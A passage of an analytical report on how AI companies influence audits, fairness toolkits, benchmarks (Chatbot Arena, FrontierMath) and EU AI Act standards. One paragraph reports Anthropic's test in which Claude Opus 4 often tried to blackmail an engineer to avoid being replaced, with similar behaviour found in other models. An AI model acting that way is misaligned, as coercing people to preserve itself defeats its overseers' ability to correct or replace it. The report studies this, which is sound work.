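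Goodman and Tréhu's longest example shows a different problem. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit, not specifically about algorithms, from Laura Murphy, formerly of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a lawyer. The auditors' 89-page report of July 2020 was harsh, and Goodman and Tréhu accept that they were independent. Sheryl Sandberg, the company's chief operating officer, replied that it would not make every change they called for, and nothing obliged it to make any. A better or more independent tool would not have helped, because the audit failed through the company's freedom to ignore it.

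Goodman and Tréhu think clear standards could fix this, and that good algorithmic audits might change technology as much as financial audits changed business. The AI Now Institute is more pessimistic, arguing that companies can absorb audits as a cost of doing business and that focusing on audits leaves campaigners with less energy for structural reforms. It prefers narrow inspections by regulators who already have a legal standard to enforce, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the hotel-search site Trivago. But regulators need tools for inspections too, so this only partly avoids the question of who makes them.

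### The argument premise by premise

None of these critics sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People who design tests, grant access or draft rules make choices that others later adopt.
2. On some of those choices, what suits AI firms differs from what suits the public.
3. Firms do enough of this work for the difference to affect results.
4. If firms had taken less part, the tests or rules would have been better.
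5. Therefore firms should have a smaller role, or somebody else should have a larger one.

The first premise is hard to deny. The second is almost as hard to deny, since a company pays for a test that delays its product while the public gets most of the benefit. The third is plausible for popular performance-analysis toolkits and for access to closed models, but weak for statements of principle, most of which come from outside the large technology firms.

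The fourth is the hard one, because nobody can observe the tools that would exist if IBM, Google and Microsoft had published none. Perhaps universities would have built broader ones, in which case the firms' influence did harm. Universities might also have built much the same tools, since SHAP has critics too despite its university origins, and then the firms' influence made little difference. Or auditors might have had only spreadsheets, in which case the firms' influence helped.

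The comparison is even harder for rules. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes investors and founders in San Francisco who are delighted by the White House's hands-off approach. If the realistic alternative to an industry standard is no standard, even a biased standard may be an improvement. Critics can answer that the absence of rules is not a neutral baseline, because the leaders of Meta and Nvidia reportedly helped to stall the executive order.

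Comparing successive drafts of a rule comes closer to showing how companies influenced it. Birhane and colleagues cite a complaint that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies helped to draft, grew weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights became optional. The earlier drafts show what the rule might have been. But an early draft can be unworkable, and companies were not the only ones asking for changes, so the drafts alone can't settle whether companies' influence made the code worse.

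### Replies to the critics

Firms have different interests. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a standards body that Meta and Nvidia did not, and a company that sells closed models has reason to expose a test that makes open ones look better than they are. This rivalry protects the public only where firms disagree, and presumably every developer prefers a cheap test to an expensive one.

Defenders also point to open-source licences, which let auditors add any metric they think AI Fairness 360 lacks. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed*, accept that openness allows some oversight, but argue that it does not by itself make power in AI less concentrated. They are writing mainly about AI systems, so their point applies less to a small fairness toolkit than to tools that need a lot of computing power. Even with a small toolkit, an auditor can add a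 metric only if someone has devised it and has time to code it.

The critics have interests of their own. Google once dismissed research by the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, which stood to gain from harm to Google, had funded it. Abdalla and Abdalla note the irony that Google was using their own argument about funding. The critics are also less independent of one another than their publications suggest. Whittaker and Birhane both contributed to a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, and Whittaker has written with West, who co-directs the institute. None of this makes the critics wrong, but their agreement should count for less than agreement among unconnected researchers.

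Groups other than AI firms might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, media companies, healthcare providers and many others. If a lawyers' association wrote the test for legal chatbots, it might set a pass mark that few human lawyers could reach. This is a good reason not to let another interested group write all the tests, but it doesn't make developers a better choice.

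The most practical objection is that tests written without developers may not fit real systems. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An outsider might test a chatbot's answers to single questions after its developer has turned it into an agent that works alone for hours. But developers can fall behind too, as OpenAI did in July, and outsiders can consult developers without giving them a veto.

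### Firms out, or a counterweight beside them

The critics differ over what should follow. Some, such as Abdalla and Abdalla, favour "sequestration", which means ending or severely curtailing financial ties between companies and the academics who study them. Their proposal concerns research money, but the same principle would keep developers off the committees that set standards. Brennan, Kak and West (2025), in *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute report to which Whittaker and Birhane contributed, go further and reject the industry's whole approach to large-scale AI. They write that a few dominant firms have constituted the field, not merely co-opted it, and that this matters whether or not the technology works well, so a better fairness toolkit would not address their objection.

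The institute's proposals in 2026 are closer to ordinary regulation. According to the AI Now Institute's *Related Press* page, its co-director Amba Kak called in September for a structure that doesn't need the industry's permission to do its job. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI employee, said companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She wants independent oversight with meaningful penalties, as in aviation and banking. Aircraft makers still test their own aircraft under such a system, so her proposal doesn't require firms to stop making assurance tools.

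Others mainly want strong outside bodies to work alongside the firms. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that industry-led audit standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts, and they propose a dedicated board to set them. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act because the act would create a market for independent verification that would draw engineers and evaluators into work outside the labs. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* that more than 100 AI experts signed a public letter in September asking for more independent oversight of the leading companies.

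While the fourth premise remains unproved, the counterweight is easier to justify than excluding firms. A second, publicly funded set of tests may reveal whether the firms' tests are bad, and if they are good, it will have cost some money and confirmed their results. Excluding firms would help only if the tests improved without them, and some knowledge would be lost either way.

But a weak counterweight may give companies legitimacy without changing them. The Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016, brought companies together with universities and charities to study good practice. The human rights organisation Access Now left, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes. Some participants thought the charities' presence mainly made the companies look legitimate. If governments fund independent assessors,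 they would also need to give them powers that the companies can't withdraw.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

To study how developers choose what to measure, researchers could compare developers' tests with tests from universities and public bodies for the same kind of system, then check both against later complaints and incident records. The critics' case would be stronger if developers' tests more often missed the harms that are expensive for developers to fix. It would be weaker if everyone's tests had the same gaps, since the missed harms would then probably be hard to measure. To study the effect of grants, researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won company funding with those who narrowly missed it. If only the winners' topics moved towards the company's interests, that would be much better evidence of influence than a count of who took money.

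Access is easier to study in principle, because someone at the company decides each request. A log of applicants, decisions, reasons and delays would show whether researchers with a record of criticism were refused more often than equally qualified colleagues. Similar approval rates would weaken the charge, unless critics had already stopped applying. The companies hold these logs, so a regulator would probably have to demand them.

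Researchers would need to trace each change between drafts of a rule to the people who asked for it. Changes that only developers wanted, and that removed a protection without making the rule more workable, would support the critics. Changes that independent engineers also requested would weaken the critics' case, as would a record of firms regularly losing arguments. Internal company documents, like those the tobacco industry had to release in litigation, could establish intent. But a regulator wouldn't need to prove intent before changing who writes the rules, because honest engineers with a narrow view of the problem can produce the same bad rule.

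## Whether the firms' tools measure what matters

Suppose a hiring model considers 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in each group are qualified. The model selects 50 people from the first group, 48 of them qualified, and 42 from the second, 30 of them qualified. The second group's selection rate is 0.84 times the first's. That is above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment practice, so an auditor who relies on the rule alone will report no sign of discrimination. But a qualified applicant had an 80% chance of selection in the first group and only 50% in the second.

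| Measure | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants selected | 50 of 100 (50%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Qualified applicants selected | 48 of 60 (80%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 2 of 40 (5%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Selected applicants who are qualified | 48 of 50 (96%) | 30 of 42 (71%) |

A good toolkit doesn't remove the problem. IBM's AI Fairness 360 includes a measure called average odds difference, which averages the gaps in the second and third rows of the table. The second group does 30 percentage points worse among qualified applicants and 25 points better among unqualified ones, so the gaps nearly cancel and average only 2.5 points. Another measure in the same toolkit averages the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction and gives 27.5 points. An employer who wanted a reassuring result could report the 2.5-point figure, which is calculated correctly.

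The selection ratio can also mislead in the other direction. If 60 people in one group and 40 in the other were qualified, and the model picked 90% of the qualified people in each, it would select 54 and 36. The ratio would be 0.67, which fails the rule, although the model treated qualified applicants alike.

Still, one good reason to use selection rates is that nobody has to decide who is qualified. An employer rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have done, and its records of who did well may reflect the prejudices of past managers. An auditor with unreliable records may be better off with the cruder measure, as long as the report explains what that measure leaves out.

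### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from US government guidelines issued in 1978. Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact, and a larger one may not.

Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, a report for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, object that programmers who turned this rule into code kept the 80% threshold but dropped the qualifications around it, and that people began to use the threshold outside hiring and outside the United States. They cite researchers who call the rule "agnostic to quality of candidates", which is the fault in the example above. The rule also ignores statistical uncertainty. In the example, chance could easily explain why the model selected 50 people from one group and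 42 from the other, but it would very rarely produce a gap as large as 48 against 30 among the qualified.

An auditor who runs a toolkit on one characteristic at a time can also miss bias against subgroups. A model can select men and women at similar rates, and Black and white applicants at similar rates, while rejecting most Black women. Researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering". New York's bias audits partly guard against it by combining sex with race and ethnicity.

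The report concentrates on tools that governments and international bodies use, promote or list. According to Andrews's *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, the researchers closely examined 18 of them, from Australia, Canada, Dubai, Ghana, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kaye and Dixon fault more than 38%, which fits seven of the 18, for mentioning, recommending or incorporating the four-fifths rule, SHAP, or a related explanation method called LIME.

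It takes little for a tool to count as faulty. A government guide that names SHAP in one sentence counts the same as software that automatically applies the 80% threshold, and the researchers did not show that any tool had led to a wrong decision. The 38% figure therefore supports the claim that officials repeat popular methods better than it supports the claim that more than a third of the tools are broken.

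Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that she agreed with the concerns. The OECD's catalogue had 15 entries that used or referred to one of the three measures. She said the OECD could not vet every tool and did not endorse those it listed, but was working on a way for people to report problems. Her reply is fair, but an official who finds a tool in the catalogue may well take the listing as a recommendation.

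The same article names three tools that refer to the rule: IBM's AI Fairness 360, the University of Chicago's Aequitas, and BlackBoxAuditing. A large firm and a university thus took the same threshold from the US government. IBM may have spread the rule further because its toolkit is popular, but it had no special commercial reason to prefer 80%.

### What SHAP explains

SHAP builds on a method that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing credit among the players in a cooperative game. In AI, the "players" are a model's inputs, and the credit to be divided is the difference between the model's output in one case and its average output.

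Suppose a hiring model gives the average applicant 40 points and one woman 80. SHAP divides the extra 40 points between her experience and her test result. The expected score is 55 if only her experience is known and 50 if only her test result is known. Experience therefore adds 15 points when it comes first (55 − 40) and 30 when it comes second (80 − 50), an average of 22.5. The test result adds 10 or 25, an average of 17.5. The two averages add up to 40, and experience looks more important.

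Suppose the analyst adds a third input, the number of years since her first job, which tracks experience exactly. Some versions of SHAP estimate missing inputs from the known ones, so they can use either experience or years since her first job to stand in for the other. These two inputs then share the credit and get 10 points each, while the test result gets 20. The test now looks most important, although the woman and her score haven't changed. One of Kaye and Dixon's objections is that the explanation depends on which inputs the analyst counts as separate players.

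They also point out that SHAP usually explains one output rather than the whole model, and that many data scientists in a survey could not accurately say what SHAP values represent. Some trusted it because it was popular. LIME relies on random samples, so it can explain the same decision differently each time someone runs it.

SHAP can still show an engineer where to look for a fault, such as when a postcode contributes heavily to a loan refusal. Kaye and Dixon cite scholars who see benefits in the method but warn that people can draw wrong conclusions from it. The danger is greatest when an auditor presents a SHAP chart as proof that a decision was justified. In the example of the woman's test, the chart divides up her points but doesn't show whether the test predicts good work.

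Since both SHAP and LIME came from a university, these weaknesses can't be blamed on a large firm's interests.

### How many tools anyone has tested

A tool can also fail by leaving out the hardest part of the work. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023), Wong, Madaio and Merrill examined what kind of work 27 AI ethics toolkits expected people to do. They found that the toolkits called for ethical work that involves many people, but gave little guidance on dealing with power and disagreement inside an organisation. In the hiring example, an engineer who found the gap between qualified applicants might still have to persuade a manager to delay the launch, and another fairness metric would not help with that.

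*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* covers many more tools, but in less detail. Its researchers looked for any evidence that the creators of 226 tools had checked whether the tools were usable or effective, and found it for 82 of them (36.3%). They counted hypothetical case studies as well as experiments, pilots and reports from real use, so the share with good evidence must be lower. But they relied on published work, and a company may have tested a tool without publishing the results.

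Of those 82 tools, 78% addressed the work of developers, 11% that of end users, and about 10% the people an AI system affects. Only two covered the whole life of a system, from deciding whether to build it to monitoring it in use: the US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist. IBM's AI Fairness 360 is also among the validated tools. These examples show that firms test at least some of their tools, but the researchers did not calculate validation rates by maker.

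For language models, the closest equivalent is a review of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. They focused on "construct validity", meaning whether a score is good evidence about the thing it is supposed to measure. For example, a set of grade-school word problems may be a valid test of simple arithmetic reasoning but a poor test of "intelligence".

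The reviewers found weaknesses in almost every benchmark. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Where the papers defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Contested definitions were especially common for alignment, where a benchmark might measure "harmlessness" even though people disagree about what is harmful.

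A developer could exploit such vagueness by choosing the definition that suits its model. But the reviewers drew these benchmarks from academic conferences, where authors have little reason to make a particular company's chatbot look safe. Harmlessness is hard to define, and conferences have apparently accepted many papers that did not define it well.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Academics also created Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began in 2023 and became very influential. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors who have not all played each other. If models A and B have scores a and b, the chance that A wins is 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)). A model with an 11-point lead over another should therefore win about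 51.6% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that large developers had tested many versions privately and were free to publish only the best one. For January to March 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. It found none from academic laboratories.

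Testing many versions of a model raises the best score even if the versions are all equally good. If a firm submitted 27 identical models, and random variation in the votes typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. A competitor that submitted only one model would not get this advantage, and might rank lower even if its model were slightly better.

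The researchers tried this on the real leaderboard with two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where many of them worked. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was noise. That is true, but a firm exploits noise when it publishes the best of many scores. Arena's better argument was that the advantage fades because visitors keep voting after a model's release, and the new votes pull a lucky score back down. Arena calculated that a developer that tested 50 versions would have an advantage of about 11 points after 3,000 votes and eventually none. It also said the researchers' simulation, which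 showed larger gains, depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed.

Both sides agree that a developer can find a better model by testing several, but they disagree about whether this is a problem. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the winning version may only be the best at pleasing Arena's visitors. Meta had already shown that these can be different models. In April 2025 Arena's organisers complained that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 model was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard separately.

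Access to the votes and requests may help large developers too. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, which others can download, together received less than a third. When the researchers trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not prove a similar gain on the leaderboard. Even so, such uneven gains are a clear reason for caution about relying on that test.

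Arena denied favouring anyone. It said that every developer could test several versions if there was capacity, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models before release in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere's position matters because it competes with the companies its researchers criticised. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* also had authors from Princeton, Stanford and other institutions, and the version at the NeurIPS conference still reports the 27 private tests.

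Arena promised to state publicly that all developers may test several versions, to mark models it had retired, and to label some scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. The label would apply only if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The software developer Simon Willison thought Arena's first public reply missed the main point, that firms could hide the scores of versions they rejected. A "provisional" label would warn readers that a score might partly reflect luck, but it would not reveal those hidden scores.

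None of the firms built this leaderboard, but they gained an advantage by using it more often than their competitors did. Developers could do the same with a university's benchmark if its organisers let them choose which results to publish.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The non-profit research group Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and announced it in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model, which scored a little over 25% on FrontierMath when other leading models scored below 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The public did not learn until then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

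Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch apologised and said it would tell future contributors about such funding from the start.

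Epoch also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, although the agreement was only verbal, as a reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* acknowledges. OpenAI staff denied using the data to guide o3's development. Outsiders can't check that directly, but they can compare a model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI has seen with its results on the others. Epoch AI made this comparison in 2026 in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

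| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Epoch AI reports that the 10-point difference on Tiers 1–3 is not statistically significant, but with only 53 problems held back, the data are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage to an advantage of about 25 points. The two sets may also differ in difficulty. That would be the likely explanation if a Google model showed the same gap, since Google has seen none of the solutions.

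In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. An AI-assisted review helped to find the errors. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The scores in the table come from the old version. Errors turned out to be a larger fault than those public criticism had focused on, which were about who paid for the benchmark and who could see it, and they had no obvious connection to either.

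The way an assessor runs a test also affects the score. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, well below OpenAI's 25%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power, or tested a different subset of the problems. Both scores could therefore be accurate, but a customer who bought the public model expecting it to match the demonstration would have been disappointed.

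Epoch still discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch has also helped to build a benchmark whose answers nobody can give a developer in advance, because nobody knows them. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Of the five models they tested, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none.

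The statements of 50 of those conjectures come from a library that Google DeepMind maintains, and the testing software builds on the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. Google's role is of little concern because mathematicians can read the public statements and Lean checks the proofs. A test of medical advice has no equivalent of Lean to check the answers, so its maker's judgement matters much more.

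### Where developers' own results hold up

Developers do not routinely inflate their scores, at least on one well-known test. Epoch AI compared eight developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own runs and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. OpenAI published a score of 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. The largest difference in the developer's favour was for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with a published score of 69.8% against Epoch's 67%.

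The comparison covers only one model per developer, and Mistral's score came from an outside evaluator whose results the company had endorsed. Epoch's own scores were uncertain by two or three points, so it could have missed a small exaggeration, though it would have noticed a large one. But a reproducible score may still measure the wrong thing, as with the hiring calculation at the start of this section, which gives 0.84 every time it is repeated.

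Developers have also published tests that made their own models look bad. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario where the company planned to replace the model. Anthropic later ran similar scenarios on other developers' models, found comparable behaviour in many of them, and released its code so others could repeat the work. A firm that wanted only flattering tests would probably not have started with this one. But the result is weaker evidence about the tests a firm chooses not to publish, and Anthropic had already built part of its reputation on warning about such dangers.

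### Comparing tools by maker

Nobody appears to have compared the validity of a large set of assurance tools by maker. The nearest comparison is by where benchmarks appear. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) divides 522 benchmarks into three overlapping groups and examines whether they capture difficulties that arise in organisations, such as interdependent tasks, unclear authority or conflicting incentives.

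| Where the benchmark appears | Number | Claims to cover such a difficulty | Measures one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry indices | 106 | 23% | 13% |
| Papers at top conferences | 321 | 22% | 17% |
| AI developers' model cards | 166 | 22% | 13% |

Benchmarks in developers' model cards, the documents that accompany new models, have much the same gap as those in academic papers. The difference between 13% and 17% could be due to chance. Model cards often include benchmarks from universities, though, so this compares the benchmarks developers choose to report rather than the ones they make.

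*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) does find a difference. It compares 43 benchmark families in reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba with 360 recent academic papers, sorting them by how far they have moved towards practical tasks and interaction. The mix differs between the two groups by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.029). But a different mix is not necessarily worse, and these groups also depend on who reports a benchmark.

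Reuel and colleagues found a much bigger contrast between developers and outsiders, which also concerns reporting. Together with the disputes over Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath, this contrast suggests that a firm's interests most affect which tests it runs, how many times it tries, and which results it publishes. The faults in the tests themselves are mostly common to the field. The four-fifths rule came from government, SHAP from a university, and the faulty mathematics problems from a project at a non-profit.

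This conclusion is better supported for older toolkits and academic benchmarks than for the tests that developers now write for chatbots and agents, because reviewers have examined few of the newer tests according to who made them. Mistakes in a large firm's tools can also affect more people. A bad default setting that would mislead a few researchers in a little-used university tool can affect thousands of customers in a major cloud product.

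Replacing IBM's toolkit with a university's would therefore not have helped the auditor in the hiring example. Having someone other than the model's vendor decide in advance which measure mattered would have helped more. Kaye and Dixon describe such a rule in Chile, where 2022 guidance tells the public body buying an AI system, not the vendor, to determine the appropriate fairness metrics. An official who cared about qualified applicants could then have asked for the second row of the table, which any of the popular toolkits could have calculated.

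## Whether taking part in standards gives firms control of them

Unlike Chile, the European Union has left many choices about how to assess AI systems to standards committees, which AI companies can send staff to. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring models, to manage risks, use suitable data and keep humans in charge, but harmonised standards are supposed to supply most of the detail. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) gives the example of Article 9, which requires the risk left after a provider's precautions to be "acceptable", though the Act sets no numerical limit. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, also points out that providers can assess most high-risk systems themselves, so in many cases nobody outside the company will check how it interprets the standard.

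### How the EU makes a harmonised standard

The procedure has five steps, and different people can change or block the text at each.

| Step | Who can change the text | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission requests a standard | The Commission sets the topics and conditions | Member states, by voting against the request; CEN and CENELEC, by refusing it |
| Experts in the committee JTC 21 write a draft | The experts, by consensus | A determined group of experts, by withholding consensus |
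| National standards bodies comment and vote | JTC 21, in response to comments | National standards bodies, by voting no |
| The Commission assesses the result | JTC 21, if the Commission finds faults | The Commission |
| The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal | Nobody, though the Commission can limit what the citation covers | The Commission, including after an objection from Parliament or a member state |

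CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. They set up JTC 21 in June 2021. The Commission sent them its first request on AI in 2023 and replaced it in 2025 with one that fits the final Act.

A company that wants a say in the drafting joins a national body, pays the membership fee and asks that body to appoint its employee to JTC 21. Seven European Commission officials follow the committee as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but the Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that they do not draft or vote. Four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups get EU money to take part, but they have no vote either.

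Companies cannot vote directly at the third step, because since 2022 EU law has reserved the decision to adopt a standard requested by the Commission for national standards bodies. The Commission left ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, out of its request for AI standards. Companies are members of ETSI in their own right, and Corporate Europe Observatory mentions reports that the Commission left it out because American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

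For the fourth step, assessing the standards, the Commission has often relied on outside consultants, including the accounting firm EY, which has several people on JTC 21 and works for companies in the industry. For the AI standards, it decided to use its own staff. About a dozen officials practised in February 2025 by reviewing all the drafts, and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. If a finished standard falls short, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" instead, although in February 2026 it had no plans to.

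The presumption of compliance starts once the Commission cites a standard. Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission is therefore the only participant with a veto at both the start and the end of the process, but it cannot rewrite a technical clause during drafting. The procedure may change, because *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) explains that the Commission has proposed a new regulation on standardisation.

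### Where the standards stand in December 2026

Only one AI standard, EN 18286, appears to have completed all five steps. It sets out a quality management system, meaning the procedures and records a provider uses to keep its AI systems within the law. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a record of the standard's progress, gives 11 June 2026 as the end of the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication at the end of July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

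A provider that follows EN 18286 gets the presumption of conformity only for its management system. Other standards are meant to cover the accuracy of its model and the quality of its data. The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, did not go to national bodies for comment until May 2026, according to the cover page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. That October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work. Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry* summarises one measure, which allows CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft directly if national bodies approve it at the comment stage. This saves months but removes a second vote at which a national body could block a text it disliked. EN 18286 still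 went through a formal vote.

The delay in the standards affected the law. The Council of the EU (2026) cited it when explaining why the AI Act needed amending. The Act's last rules were due to apply in August 2027, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, now gives 2028 as the expected date for full effect. A company that disliked the Act's requirements could therefore benefit from a slow committee even if it failed to change the wording.

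### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to it, then added others whom colleagues' posts or conference biographies described as members. It found 143:

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
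| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group adds the first two rows together and concludes that corporate interests held 55% of the places. It concedes that the list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. The European Commission wrote in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that it had access to a list of more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200 and none of the 57 missing people worked for a company or consultancy, the corporate share would be 39%. If all of them did, it would be about 68%. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives a figure of more than 300, so the committee has probably grown since.

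"Corporate" also covers many companies other than large technology firms. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, in industries such as telecoms and medical devices. The group found four current employees of Microsoft, four of IBM, two of Amazon and at least one of Google. Those 11 people make up about 8% of the sample, or about 10% with Huawei's four. That is a large share for five companies, since most others had one representative each, but far from a majority.

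In January 2025 the Commission accepted that most participants came from industry and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21. It cited a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025.

These statements may conflict less than they seem. If the questionnaire let consultants describe themselves as independent, Corporate Europe Observatory's own figures would put industry at 38% and everyone else at 62%. Outsiders can't check this because the results are on a members-only platform. Even that platform's membership list gives only the national body that appointed each expert, not the employer. The dispute therefore depends partly on whom the consultants work for, which they don't have to disclose.

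### Why a seat is worth more to some than to others

A headcount gives equal weight to an employee who attends twice a year and one who drafts every week. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. Large companies can pay people to be among those five.

Firms can also join several national bodies. One expert described seeing people from seven countries put forward very similar views in a meeting, then learning that they all had the same line manager. The rule that only countries vote gives limited protection if one company helps form the positions of several countries. According to the group, Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position, but can influence how the committee reaches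 it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 study of civil society in AI standards identified time, cost and expertise as the main obstacles for organisations outside industry. These obstacles reinforce one another. A small charity may have one person who understands discrimination law, and that person would have to spend months learning how a standards committee works before they could change a sentence in a standard. An expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

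EU grants give four organisations some help with standards work. The consumer organisation ANEC gets an average of €1.37 million a year, the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and Small Business Standards €1.65 million. The grants are for work on all standards, of which AI is a small part. The Commission's evaluation found that EU funding offsets most of the costs, but that the four organisations still struggle to contribute to international standards.

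Some of them have used their places well. Small Business Standards runs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. This is again evidence only of taking part, since nobody outside the committee can see which sentences ANEC changed.

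### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The history of EN 18286 gives a better idea of whether large firms got what they wanted. Marta Janczarski, a Microsoft employee, had edited the existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and she became the editor of the corresponding work in JTC 21. An expert on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to adopt the international standard for the AI Act.

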